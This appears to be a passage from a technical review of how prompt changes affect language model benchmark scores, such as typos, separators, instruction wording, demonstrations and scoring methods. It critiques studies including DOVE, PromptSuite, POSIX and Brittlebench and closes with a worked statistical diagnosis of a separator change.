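The rank correlations give a better idea of how far the models moved. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Without demonstrations, spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, which is slightly more disruption than one such swap. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63, a little more disruption than moving one model three places would cause.

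They also tested pairs of changes on Qwen3-8B with MMLU, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points. The model's largest average losses from single changes across the six test sets were 16.5 points for padding and 8.5 for word-level noise. These add up to about 25, so some pairs probably did more harm together than separately. The order of the changes also affected the result, perhaps only because it can alter the final text. This experiment covered only one model and one test set, so the 45-point figure may not apply to others.

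### Typos and other noise in the question

Noise in the instance content can remove information, unlike a paraphrase, which asks the same question in different words. For example, if a chemistry question loses the "r" in "iron", it becomes a question about an ion, and even a perfect reader might answer it incorrectly. Some of the accuracy lost to noise may therefore come from damaged questions rather than a weakness in the model.

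The separate results for word-level changes help to show how much this matters. The figures are again losses in percentage points.

| Change | What it removes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Some letters | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Dropped function words | Whole words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| Runs of extra spaces | Nothing | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Merged words | Gaps between words | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
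| Split words | Nothing | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Nothing | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

For GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, the two most harmful changes remove letters or words, as we would expect if lost information were the main problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful change is adding runs of spaces, which lost information can't explain because every letter stays in place.

The amount of noise also matters, and Brittlebench's default typos are far more frequent than most people's. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to prompts for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an earlier test on clinical questions in which GPT-4's score did not fall even with three altered characters. The two results are compatible, since three wrong characters are a much milder change.

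Milder edits can still flip individual answers without much change in average accuracy. Tran altered the questions in ARC-Challenge but not the answer options. Swapping in easily confused words barely changed each model's accuracy, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

Noise does the most damage when the model has to reproduce part of the prompt. In HumanEval, the model completes a piece of code, and word-level noise lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied errors from the prompt into their programs, such as "numbe r" for "number", so the code wouldn't run. The low scores therefore don't show that the models misunderstood the problems. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, which have no code to copy, the same kind of noise lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 15 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 3.

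Adding irrelevant context keeps all the original information, but the model has to work out which text to ignore. In the clinical test that Alkaeed cites, distracting sentences lowered performance by 20% for LLaMA-2-7B and 38% for Mistral, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. These models are old, and the figures are second-hand. In Brittlebench, adding a persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 14.8 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.0. Such additions can also help. On GSM8K, added context raised Llama-3.3-70B's average from 53.8% to 65.6%.

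Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning protects Claude Opus 4.5 from noise in the form of typos, dropped function words and extra spaces. Noise lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without such reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). These losses are smaller than those in the tables partly because the analysis left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer. Romanou and colleagues describe the difference between the two losses, which is statistically significant, as a small gain in robustness. But there is almost no gain relative to the error rate, which noise raised by about a third in both cases, from 8.00% to 10.79% without step-by-step reasoning and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it.

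## Which component matters most

To rank the components, an experimenter has to change several of them on the same models and items. The instruction mattered most in some experiments that did this, while the demonstrations or the format mattered most in others. The ranking can also change from task to task within one experiment.

### PromptSuite's single-component experiment

Habba and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K and SQuAD, a reading test with questions about short passages. They took 50 items from each task and, for each component, made 20 variants of every item that changed only that component. They paraphrased the instruction, altered the prompt format, edited the demonstrations, or made surface changes to the instance content, such as typos and extra spaces. With four components, three tasks and two models, this came to 24,000 answers.

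The ranking of components by their effect on accuracy differed between tasks, even for a single model. Editing the demonstrations made Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy vary widely on GPQA-Diamond but hardly at all on the other two tasks. Changing the format had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but a larger effect on SQuAD.

On 50 items, equally good variants can differ widely in accuracy by chance, so narrow spreads are easier to interpret than wide ones. If 20 formats gave GPT-4o-mini nearly the same accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, both the effect of format and the run-to-run noise must have been small. When Habba and colleagues varied the instruction, format and demonstrations together, the same model's accuracy ranged from 20% to 50%, so most of that range probably came from the instruction or the demonstrations.

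The edits varied in size. Editing the demonstrations could change which examples appeared, how many there were and their order, while a format variant might only replace a colon.

### The marginal effects in DOVE

*DOVE*, from March 2025, is a much larger experiment on multiple-choice questions. Habba and colleagues varied five features of the prompt: the phrasing of the instruction (13 versions), the separator between options (7), the option labels (6), the order of the options (6), and whether the prompt had five demonstrations or none. The combinations give 6,552 prompts per item. The team tested 100 items from each of 78 data sets on five open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and collected about 250 million answers.

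To isolate the effect of one feature, Habba and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the prompts that shared the same value for it, such as all those with Roman numerals. Every feature affected accuracy. For Mistral-7B, the best and worst phrasings differed by 8 points. The best value also varied by model. An OLMo model did best with Greek letters as option labels, while Mistral did better with two other kinds. The researchers leave the relative importance of the features to future research.

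Ranking the features by the gap between their best and worst values would favor features with more values, which tend to have larger gaps. If the effects of all the values came from the same normal distribution, the expected gap would be 3.3 standard deviations for the 13 phrasings and only 1.1 for the two demonstration settings, so phrasing would look three times as influential. Comparing standard deviations would remove this bias, although two values give a very rough estimate.

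The most extreme result is OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. It ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the prompt. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain 1%. One option order puts the correct answer first for every item. A model that nearly always chose the first option would score close to 100% with that order, and close to zero if the correct answer were never first. Position bias may therefore explain much of the range.

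Prompts with five demonstrations had a narrower spread of scores than prompts with none, though the spread still exceeded 20 points on every data set shown. On a few data sets, such as the law questions in MMLU-Pro, demonstrations made little difference to the spread. Where they narrowed it, they changed how much the other features mattered, and an average for each feature doesn't show that change.

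### PromptAnatomy's attacks

Zheng and colleagues used their labelled prompts to attack one component at a time. They tested five models on four tasks: checking answers to biomedical questions (PubMedQA), translating Latin, rating passwords and writing code. Each attack inserted special characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, rewrote a sentence or deleted the whole component. They found the directive was the most vulnerable, followed by additional information, while the role and the output formatting were relatively robust.

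The paper's attack success rate is the share of edited prompts on which the model fails. It includes items that the model would have failed without the edits, and the paper gives no failure rates for the original prompts. The only available comparison is with a control group, where the edits supposedly affect no meaningful component. The table shows failure rates on PubMedQA.

| Model | Directive deleted | Control for deletion | Directive rewritten | Control for rewriting |
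|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 77.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.5% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 54.0% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 56.5% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% |

With the directive deleted, GPT-4o failed 77.5% of the time, 25 points more than in the control, so most of those failures would have occurred anyway. Averaged over the five models, deleting the directive raised the failure rate by 30 points, and rewriting it raised the rate by 6. The directive was still the most harmful component to rewrite for every model, but for GPT-4o the failure rate after rewriting differed from the control by only 1.5 points.

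Deleting a component measures how much it contributes, and here the directive includes the question. On the translation task, deleting the directive removes the Latin text, and all five models failed at least 99% of the time. PubMedQA answers are "yes" or "no", so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Llama-3.3-70B was never right without the directive, so it had almost certainly stopped answering "yes" or "no".

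The control prompt also had text deleted from it. Zheng and colleagues write that it had the lowest failure rates, but on PubMedQA every model's failure rate was 4 to 10 points lower with the role deleted than with the control deletion. The control deletion probably removed something useful, in which case the 25 points for GPT-4o are an underestimate.

A second set of results keeps only the 20% of edits that most increased the prompt's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For GPT-4o on PubMedQA, this filter raised the failure rate from 52.5% to 75.0% for deletions of additional information, but only from 77.5% to 78.5% for deletions of the directive. The gap between them shrank from 25 points to 3.5. The filtered figures are useful for defending against deliberate attacks, but they don't describe the effect of a typical edit.

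### Two experiments on open-weight models

*Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) tested 1,536 set-ups on 600 items from ANLI, a deliberately difficult entailment test. The models were LLaMA base models and their instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca. The quality of the instruction around the test item had by far the largest average effect on accuracy. Using five demonstrations instead of two, or balancing their labels, had little effect.

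The design favoured that result. Weber and colleagues tested 15 templates, then used the two best as high-quality instructions and the two worst as low-quality ones. A factor made from the extremes will almost always look strong. When they compared two templates with similar accuracy, many individual predictions changed, but the average effect had no consistent direction. Some templates also used different answer words, so the instruction factor includes part of what PromptSuite would call format.

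By contrast, the software drew new demonstrations for every item, so lucky and unlucky choices averaged out. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected an effect of choosing one fixed set of demonstrations over another.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared 20 templates, 20 paraphrases and 20 sets of spelling errors for each item. Their index measures how much the probability of a response changes when one variant of the prompt replaces another:

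ψ = average over pairs of variants of |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / Lⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two variants, yⱼ is the model's response to xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the length of that response in tokens. A value of 0 means the change makes no difference, and 1.1 means the probability typically changes by a factor of about three per token. The table gives zero-shot results for six of the eight models. Alpaca here is a set of open-ended requests, which the Alpaca models were trained on.

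| Model | MMLU, template | MMLU, paraphrase | Alpaca, template | Alpaca, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.120 | 0.160 | 0.202 | 0.252 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.164 | 0.660 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.222 | 0.108 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.464 | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.296 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.672 | 0.189 | 0.369 | 0.281 |
| OLMo-7B Instruct | 1.499 | 0.831 | 0.192 | 0.633 |

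Templates had the largest effect on MMLU for all eight models. On the open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect for six of the eight. The paraphrases reword the question itself, so the MMLU comparison is between format and instance content and does not test the fixed instruction.

A large value on MMLU doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose a different option. Chatterjee and colleagues generated five tokens per answer, but an answer letter needs only one or two, so some of the template effect could come from what the model writes after the letter.

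*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) has a similar limitation. In most of the models it covers, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) than the question did. But a template can raise or lower the logits of all the answer letters together without changing the model's choice.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table adds two experiments from earlier sections, by Shivagunde and colleagues and by Romanou and colleagues (Brittlebench).

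| Study | Parts compared | Kind of change | Models | Measure | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSuite | All four components | Meaning-preserving edits, including new demonstrations | GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy, or word overlap for SQuAD | Depends on model and task |
| DOVE | Phrasing, three features of the options, demonstrations | Meaning-preserving edits; demonstrations present or absent | Five, 1B to 8B | Accuracy | None given |
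| PromptAnatomy | Role, directive, additional information, output formatting, examples | Noise, rewriting and deletion | Five, including GPT-4o | Failure rate | Directive first, role among the last |
| Weber and colleagues | Instruction templates, set-up of demonstrations | Best against worst templates; number and labels of demonstrations | LLaMA and Alpaca, 7B to 65B | Accuracy | Instruction first |
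| Chatterjee and colleagues | Template, question wording, spelling | Meaning-preserving edits | Eight, 7B to 8B | Change in log-probability | Template first on MMLU, paraphrase usually first on Alpaca |
| Shivagunde and colleagues | Instructions, demonstration inputs and labels | Removal and corruption | Ten, 1.5B to 70B | Exact match | Demonstrations first, especially their labels |
| Brittlebench | Format, question wording, added context | Mostly meaning-preserving edits | Open-weight and commercial | Accuracy loss | Usually padding or word-level noise first, paraphrase last |

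Some of the disagreement comes from comparing the effect of removing a component with the effect of rewording it. Shivagunde and colleagues found that demonstrations mattered most because removing them left base models without an example of the expected answer. In PromptAnatomy, the directive mattered most largely because deleting it removed the question. Neither result conflicts with the small losses from paraphrasing in Brittlebench, since a model can depend completely on a question and still handle different wordings of it.

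The studies also differ in how strongly they change each component. Weber and colleagues compared the best templates with the worst but changed the number of demonstrations only modestly. PromptSuite used ordinary paraphrases but edited the demonstrations thoroughly. An experimenter could reverse either ranking by making one kind of edit milder and the other more severe.

Instruction tuning can also change how the components rank. Chatterjee and colleagues tested four pairs of base and tuned models. On the open-ended requests, every tuned model was more sensitive to paraphrases than its base model, but no more sensitive to templates. For Mistral-7B, paraphrases and template changes had nearly equal effects before tuning, but paraphrases had a much larger effect afterwards. This is probably because a tuned model acts on the details of a request, so different wording leads to a different reply.

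On MMLU, adding a single demonstration reduced the template sensitivity of the base Mistral model from 1.222 to 0.200, but that of the Instruct version only from 1.464 to 1.387. A comparison of these models would therefore depend on whether the prompt was zero-shot or one-shot.

The type of task determines what a change to the prompt can affect. The format of a multiple-choice prompt includes labels, separators and a required answer form. An open-ended request has little layout to change, and its wording determines what the model should write about.

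### Putting format and demonstrations on one scale

Researchers can easily use one scale, such as accuracy or the log-probability in POSIX, to measure the effects of changing any component. Lauziere and colleagues, for example, put instructions and solved arithmetic problems into the same regression.

The size of the changes is harder to equate. Counting edited characters doesn't work, because replacing a colon changes only one character but can sometimes matter more than replacing five demonstrations, which changes hundreds. Format and demonstrations also overlap. The character between demonstrations, which Su and colleagues varied, is part of the format but exists only in few-shot prompts.

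A better basis for comparison is how much each component varies in practice. Different researchers testing the same model would write different instructions, choose different layouts and draw different examples, and we can ask which of these choices contributes most to the differences in their scores. A fair experiment on that question would need to:

1. Collect variants that people might plausibly use, such as instructions by several authors, layouts from published tests and random sets of examples from one pool.
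2. Use the same number of variants for each component, and give every item the same demonstrations within a variant.
3. Combine the variants at random, so that each component's effect is an average over many states of the others.
4. Rerun some identical prompts to measure noise.
5. Report each component's standard deviation with its margin of error, along with the number of answers that changed.

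Testing random combinations also avoids relying on one original prompt that may be unusually good. In 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects in DOVE, Mistral's accuracy with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts. If an experiment started from such a prompt and changed one component at a time, most changes would look harmful.

The ranking would still apply only to the chosen pools. Instructions from experienced test designers would probably vary less than instructions from the general public, so the instruction would look less important.

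### Testing a small subset first

Habba and colleagues suggest that practitioners use a small subset of the data to find the most influential components, then run a large test that varies only those. How much this saves depends on the size of the full test. Their single-component experiment took 4,000 calls per model and task. Running 25 variants on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions takes 4,950 calls, so a trial of that size would need almost as many calls as the full test. For MMLU, with 14,042 questions, 25 variants take about 351,000 calls, and the trial would add about 1%.

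A small trial can detect a very large effect, such as that of the demonstrations on Llama-3.3-70B, but it is poor at ranking components with similar effects. With 20 variants of each component, the standard deviation of one component's scores must be about 1.6 times another's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, assuming roughly normal and independent scores. The results may also not transfer to other models or tasks, since PromptSuite's experiment found different patterns across both. For example, a trial of GPT-4o-mini on GPQA-Diamond would have wrongly suggested that the format could stay fixed on SQuAD.

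Dropping a component that matters is a worse mistake than keeping one that has no effect, because it makes the final scores look more stable than they are, while keeping an extra component only wastes some variants. It is therefore safer to drop only components whose effects are clearly negligible than to keep only the one with the largest effect. Testing components separately can also miss pairs of changes that are harmful only in combination.

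If the aim is only to estimate a model's typical score, testing a random sample of combinations is often enough, without a trial to find which component matters most. A prompt that changes all four components takes one model call, just like a prompt that changes one. The trial is more useful when new variants take a lot of work to write and check.

Random combinations can also help in choosing a good prompt. Habba and colleagues simulated this choice with the zero-shot data in *DOVE*. Picking the value of each feature separately, by highest average score, worked about as well as a linear regression and better than picking the best complete prompt in the sample. Picking the best complete prompt became reliable only after tens of millions of observations.

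## Finding the cause of a measured effect

If an experimenter changes only the separator in a prompt and the model's score drops by too much to be chance, the new separator caused the drop. The experiment doesn't show why, and several explanations may apply at once. The model may write its answer in a form that the scoring software misses, or fail to recognise where the question ends. The separator's characters may be unfamiliar to the model or split into different tokens. The model may also start to favour one option letter. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter needs follow-up tests whose results would differ depending on which ones are correct.

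### Scoring

Software that searches a reply for the answer can miss a correct one, as it did with Karmakar and Chatterjee's step-by-step prompt. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers avoids this problem but may favour one layout. Sclar and colleagues found that the ranking of two separators reversed when they changed the scoring rule.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six test sets, using 12 templates per set that varied the instruction and how they asked for an answer. They scored the models in two ways on five of the sets. The conventional method compared answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions, extracted the final answer on mathematics problems, and counted shared words on questions about stories. In the other method,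 Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the model's written reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the conventional method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with the judge. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, using the same models for both methods.

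| Test set | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH, where the conventional software could already recognise equivalent expressions. On GPQA-Diamond, the paper's main correlation for the judge is 0.90, but that includes three commercial models. These models probably stay near the top with any template, which raises the correlation.

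The multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring method and whether the model writes a reply, because the judge reads a written reply and the conventional method doesn't use one. Five of the 12 templates ask the model to begin with words such as "The answer is". If the software compared the options' probabilities right after the prompt, then for these templates it tested a reply that the model would not have given. Applying a simple extraction rule to the written replies would show whether the improvement came from the judge or just from letting the model write.

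Three students also marked replies to 50 questions from each test set, with one model per set and all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right or wrong with every template, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal effect. But correctness changed at least once on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Some of these changes may be run-to-run noise, but better scoring doesn't remove them all. The results are stronger evidence that average accuracy is stable than that individual answers are.

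*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how sensitive 25 judging models are to the wording of their instructions. Each model received two wordings of each instruction, and each wording was sent twice so that the disagreement on identical prompts could be subtracted from the disagreement between wordings. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they checked whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when they chose the better response, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant passage. These averages exclude cases where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because rewording can't reduce agreement much when it is already low.

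This doesn't refute Hua and colleagues. Their judge compared answers with the correct one, which is easier than rating coherence, and its instruction stayed the same across templates. Still, a different judging instruction might have shifted all the scores, so a sample of any judge's verdicts is worth checking by hand.

The basic test for a scoring problem is to read the replies to both prompts and rescore them all by the same rule. Correcting only the lower score would bias the comparison.

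### A changed or clarified task

Checking each variant's meaning before the run should catch most variants that change the task, but it may miss one that only makes an unclear task clearer.

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten fuller ones that stated the task and listed the permitted labels. They determined the model's answer by comparing label probabilities. On MMLU, the base model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts (standard deviation 14.4 points) and 57.0% with the fuller ones (standard deviation 0.6 points). But on AG News, LLaMA-2-13B did better with the minimal prompts (60.5% against 49.4%). An unclear task statement can therefore explain a lot of sensitivity in some cases and none in others.

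With minimal prompts, the labels often had tiny probabilities because the model was about to write something else, but comparing those probabilities could still be informative. On AG News, the minimal prompts with the lowest label probabilities, around 0.002%, led Llama-3.1-8B to the right topic 66% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Pecher and colleagues describe decisions based on such small probabilities as more or less random, but this result from their own experiments suggests otherwise.

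If a prompt seems unclear, the experimenter can add the missing information and see whether the performance loss disappears. Su and colleagues did this by naming the character that separated the demonstrations. The table compares results without and with the character's name across 30 separators. The spreads come from the study's full results.

| Model and test | Average accuracy | Best minus worst separator |
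|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8% → 42.7% | 18 → 18 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7% → 76.5% | 16 → 16 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7% → 63.9% | 25 → 16 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9% → 57.8% | 29 → 46 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2% → 77.8% | 40 → 18 points |

Su and colleagues call this an improvement in robustness, but the spread shrank in only two of the five cases and grew in one. Uncertainty about the separator may explain part of the low averages, but it usually doesn't explain why some separators work better than others. The large gains on CommonsenseQA may also have come from telling the model that multiple-choice questions with answers would follow, as the added sentence did. The MMLU prompts already had an opening description.

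Another test is to check which way the answers change. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues) uses prompts that emphasise one relation between two sentences, such as contradiction, and measures how much more often the model gives the emphasised answer than it does with a neutral prompt. A shift towards that answer suggests that the wording changed how the model interpreted the task. Changes in all directions would fit that explanation less well.

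### Different tokens and unfamiliar text

Two prompts that look the same can reach the model as different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines multiple-choice prompts that end with "Answer:". Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. The software can put the space in the prompt and look up the probability of "D", or leave the space out and look up the probability of the token that includes it.

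On MMLU, all 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. On HellaSwag, the difference for Qwen2.5-72B was over 11 points. The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step before answering, its gain fell from 2.5 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5. This is partly a scoring effect, since the software looks up a different token, but it shows that tokens can matter when the visible text is identical.

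To investigate a token effect, an experimenter can run both prompts through the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and compare the results. Comparing only the token counts isn't enough. In examples that Tran selected, one answer flipped after a doubled space lengthened the token sequence, and another flipped after a word change that left the length the same.

Unfamiliarity is harder to test, because researchers often don't know how common a layout was in a model's training data. Su and colleagues counted a few separators in a public set of training examples, and the most common was the line break, which generally worked well. The published table doesn't list a frequency for the exclamation mark, which also worked well.

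They also trained a small Llama model on examples with randomly varied separators, which should help if unfamiliarity is the problem. Varying the separators brought no consistent improvement, but after ordinary training on the same data, the model's MMLU scores differed by only about 1 point across the 30 separators, so there was almost no sensitivity left to remove.

### Favoured labels and positions

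A model may be biased towards one label or position, and a new layout can strengthen or weaken this bias. If the correct answers are evenly spread and a model chooses A for 25% of items with the old separator but 40% with the new one, the new separator has probably increased a bias towards A. Rotating the options shows whether the bias is towards the letter and its position or towards the content of particular options. Changing the letters but not the order then shows whether the letter or the position matters.

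Another test for label bias is to correct the model's label probabilities with the calibration method from Zhao and colleagues. Pecher and colleagues did this, using an empty input in place of the item to estimate the bias. For the base model LLaMA-3.2-3B, classifying film reviews with the fuller prompts, calibration cut the standard deviation across prompts from 11.9 to 7.0 points, so label bias probably caused part of that spread. For Llama-3.1-8B with minimal prompts on the same task, the standard deviation barely changed (7.3 to 7.4). On AG News, calibration lowered LLaMA-2-13B's average with minimal prompts from 60.5% to 45.9%. The bias on an empty input may differ from the bias on real items, so a failed correction doesn't rule out label bias.

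Position bias can also make a model look stable when it isn't. An earlier version of JudgeSense always put the correct candidate first, and most judges appeared perfectly consistent when the instruction was reworded. A judge that always answered "A" would have got the same result. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, and the new one presents every pair in both orders.

### Evidence from inside the model

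Some researchers look for causes in the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* treats the log-probability of the next token as a function of this hidden state. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

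log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, or how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the approximate difference:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars denote the norm, or length, of a vector. In 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, this limit tended to increase through the layers because the hidden states moved apart. For Llama3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between them grew from nearly 0 to about 70. According to the paper, language models are sensitive because they spread out prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier pulls examples of the same class together.

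There are three problems with this argument. First, a high limit allows a large difference but doesn't require one. If ‖g‖ is 0.1 and the distance is 70, the limit is 7, but the approximate difference is zero when the hidden state moves at right angles to the gradient. Second, the straight-line approximation is reliable only over short distances. Third, the image classifier's distances come from vectors scaled to length 1, which can't be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so some of the growth may come from the vectors getting longer.

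The paper also tests the idea by copying the hidden state from one prompt into the other partway through the calculation. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without copying. Copying a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. But copying makes the two calculations more alike by design, especially near the end. The result shows that the difference passes through the hidden state, but not what causes it.

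Other evidence concerns attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look up a key in a list, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Attention scores for the correct key were 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. These scores come from removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. A model that finds the right entry will depend more on the correct key, so the higher score could be a result of success rather than its cause. The test also covers only one task and two separators, and it doesn't measure attention to the instruction, format, demonstrations and instance content separately. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that attention doesn't always explain a model's decisions faithfully.

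Changing a model's internal activity is a stronger test of cause than observing it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention heads (the units that carry out attention) whose output, converted to words, describes the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital, whether the prompt used an instruction or demonstrations. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

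These heads were less active on prompts that led to wrong answers. Yang and colleagues replaced their activity with a scaled-up average from successful prompts, which corrected some of the errors. In a related experiment with bare inputs such as "Japan:", activity from a different task, naming the currency, did not have the same effect, so adding just any activity isn't enough. But strengthening the signal for the right task might help even if a weak signal didn't cause the original error. The main tasks were also very simple, such as naming a capital or an antonym, so weak task signals may not explain why changing the separator affects performance on a science exam.

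### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a model answers 500 multiple-choice questions with no demonstrations. It scores 72% with the original prompt, which ends with "Answer:". Replacing the colon after each field label with two vertical bars lowers the score to 58%. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

The experimenter first reads all 1,000 replies and scores them by one rule. With the bars, the model often writes "|| B" instead of "B", which the software marks wrong because it accepts only a letter at the start. Rescoring adds 50 correct answers for the new prompt, which raises its score from 58% to 68%, and none for the original. The scoring rule therefore accounts for 10 points of the 14-point difference.

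The remaining 4 points could be chance. Only the original prompt gets 38 of the items right, and only the new one gets 18 right, so

z = (38 − 18) / √(38 + 18) = 2.7

which is statistically significant. To measure the run-to-run noise directly, the experimenter corrects the software, checks it against the hand scores and runs each prompt five times. A second separator, a dash, shows whether any departure from the colon is harmful.

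| Separator | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 71.2% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Vertical bars | 67.4% | 68.6% | 68.0% |
| Dash | 71.0% | 72.2% | 71.6% |

The ranges for the colon and the bars don't overlap, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the gap. The dash does almost as well as the colon, so good performance doesn't depend on the colon in particular.

The experimenter can conclude that the bars make this model choose the wrong option more often on this test, which lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The other 10 points of the drop are not evidence about the model's knowledge, but they matter to anyone whose software requires a bare letter, because that user gets 58% accuracy.

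The cause of the 4-point loss is still unknown. The bars may be unfamiliar, split into awkward tokens, obscure where the answer goes or increase a bias towards one letter. The experimenter could test for letter bias by counting how often the model chose each letter in the replies already collected. Adding a sentence that says the answer goes after the bars would test whether the layout is unclear. If neither test explains the loss, the experimenter could try several other separators, some common and some rare, and compare how the tokenizer splits them. Results from a dash alone are not enough, because a dash differs from the bars in both familiarity and tokenization.
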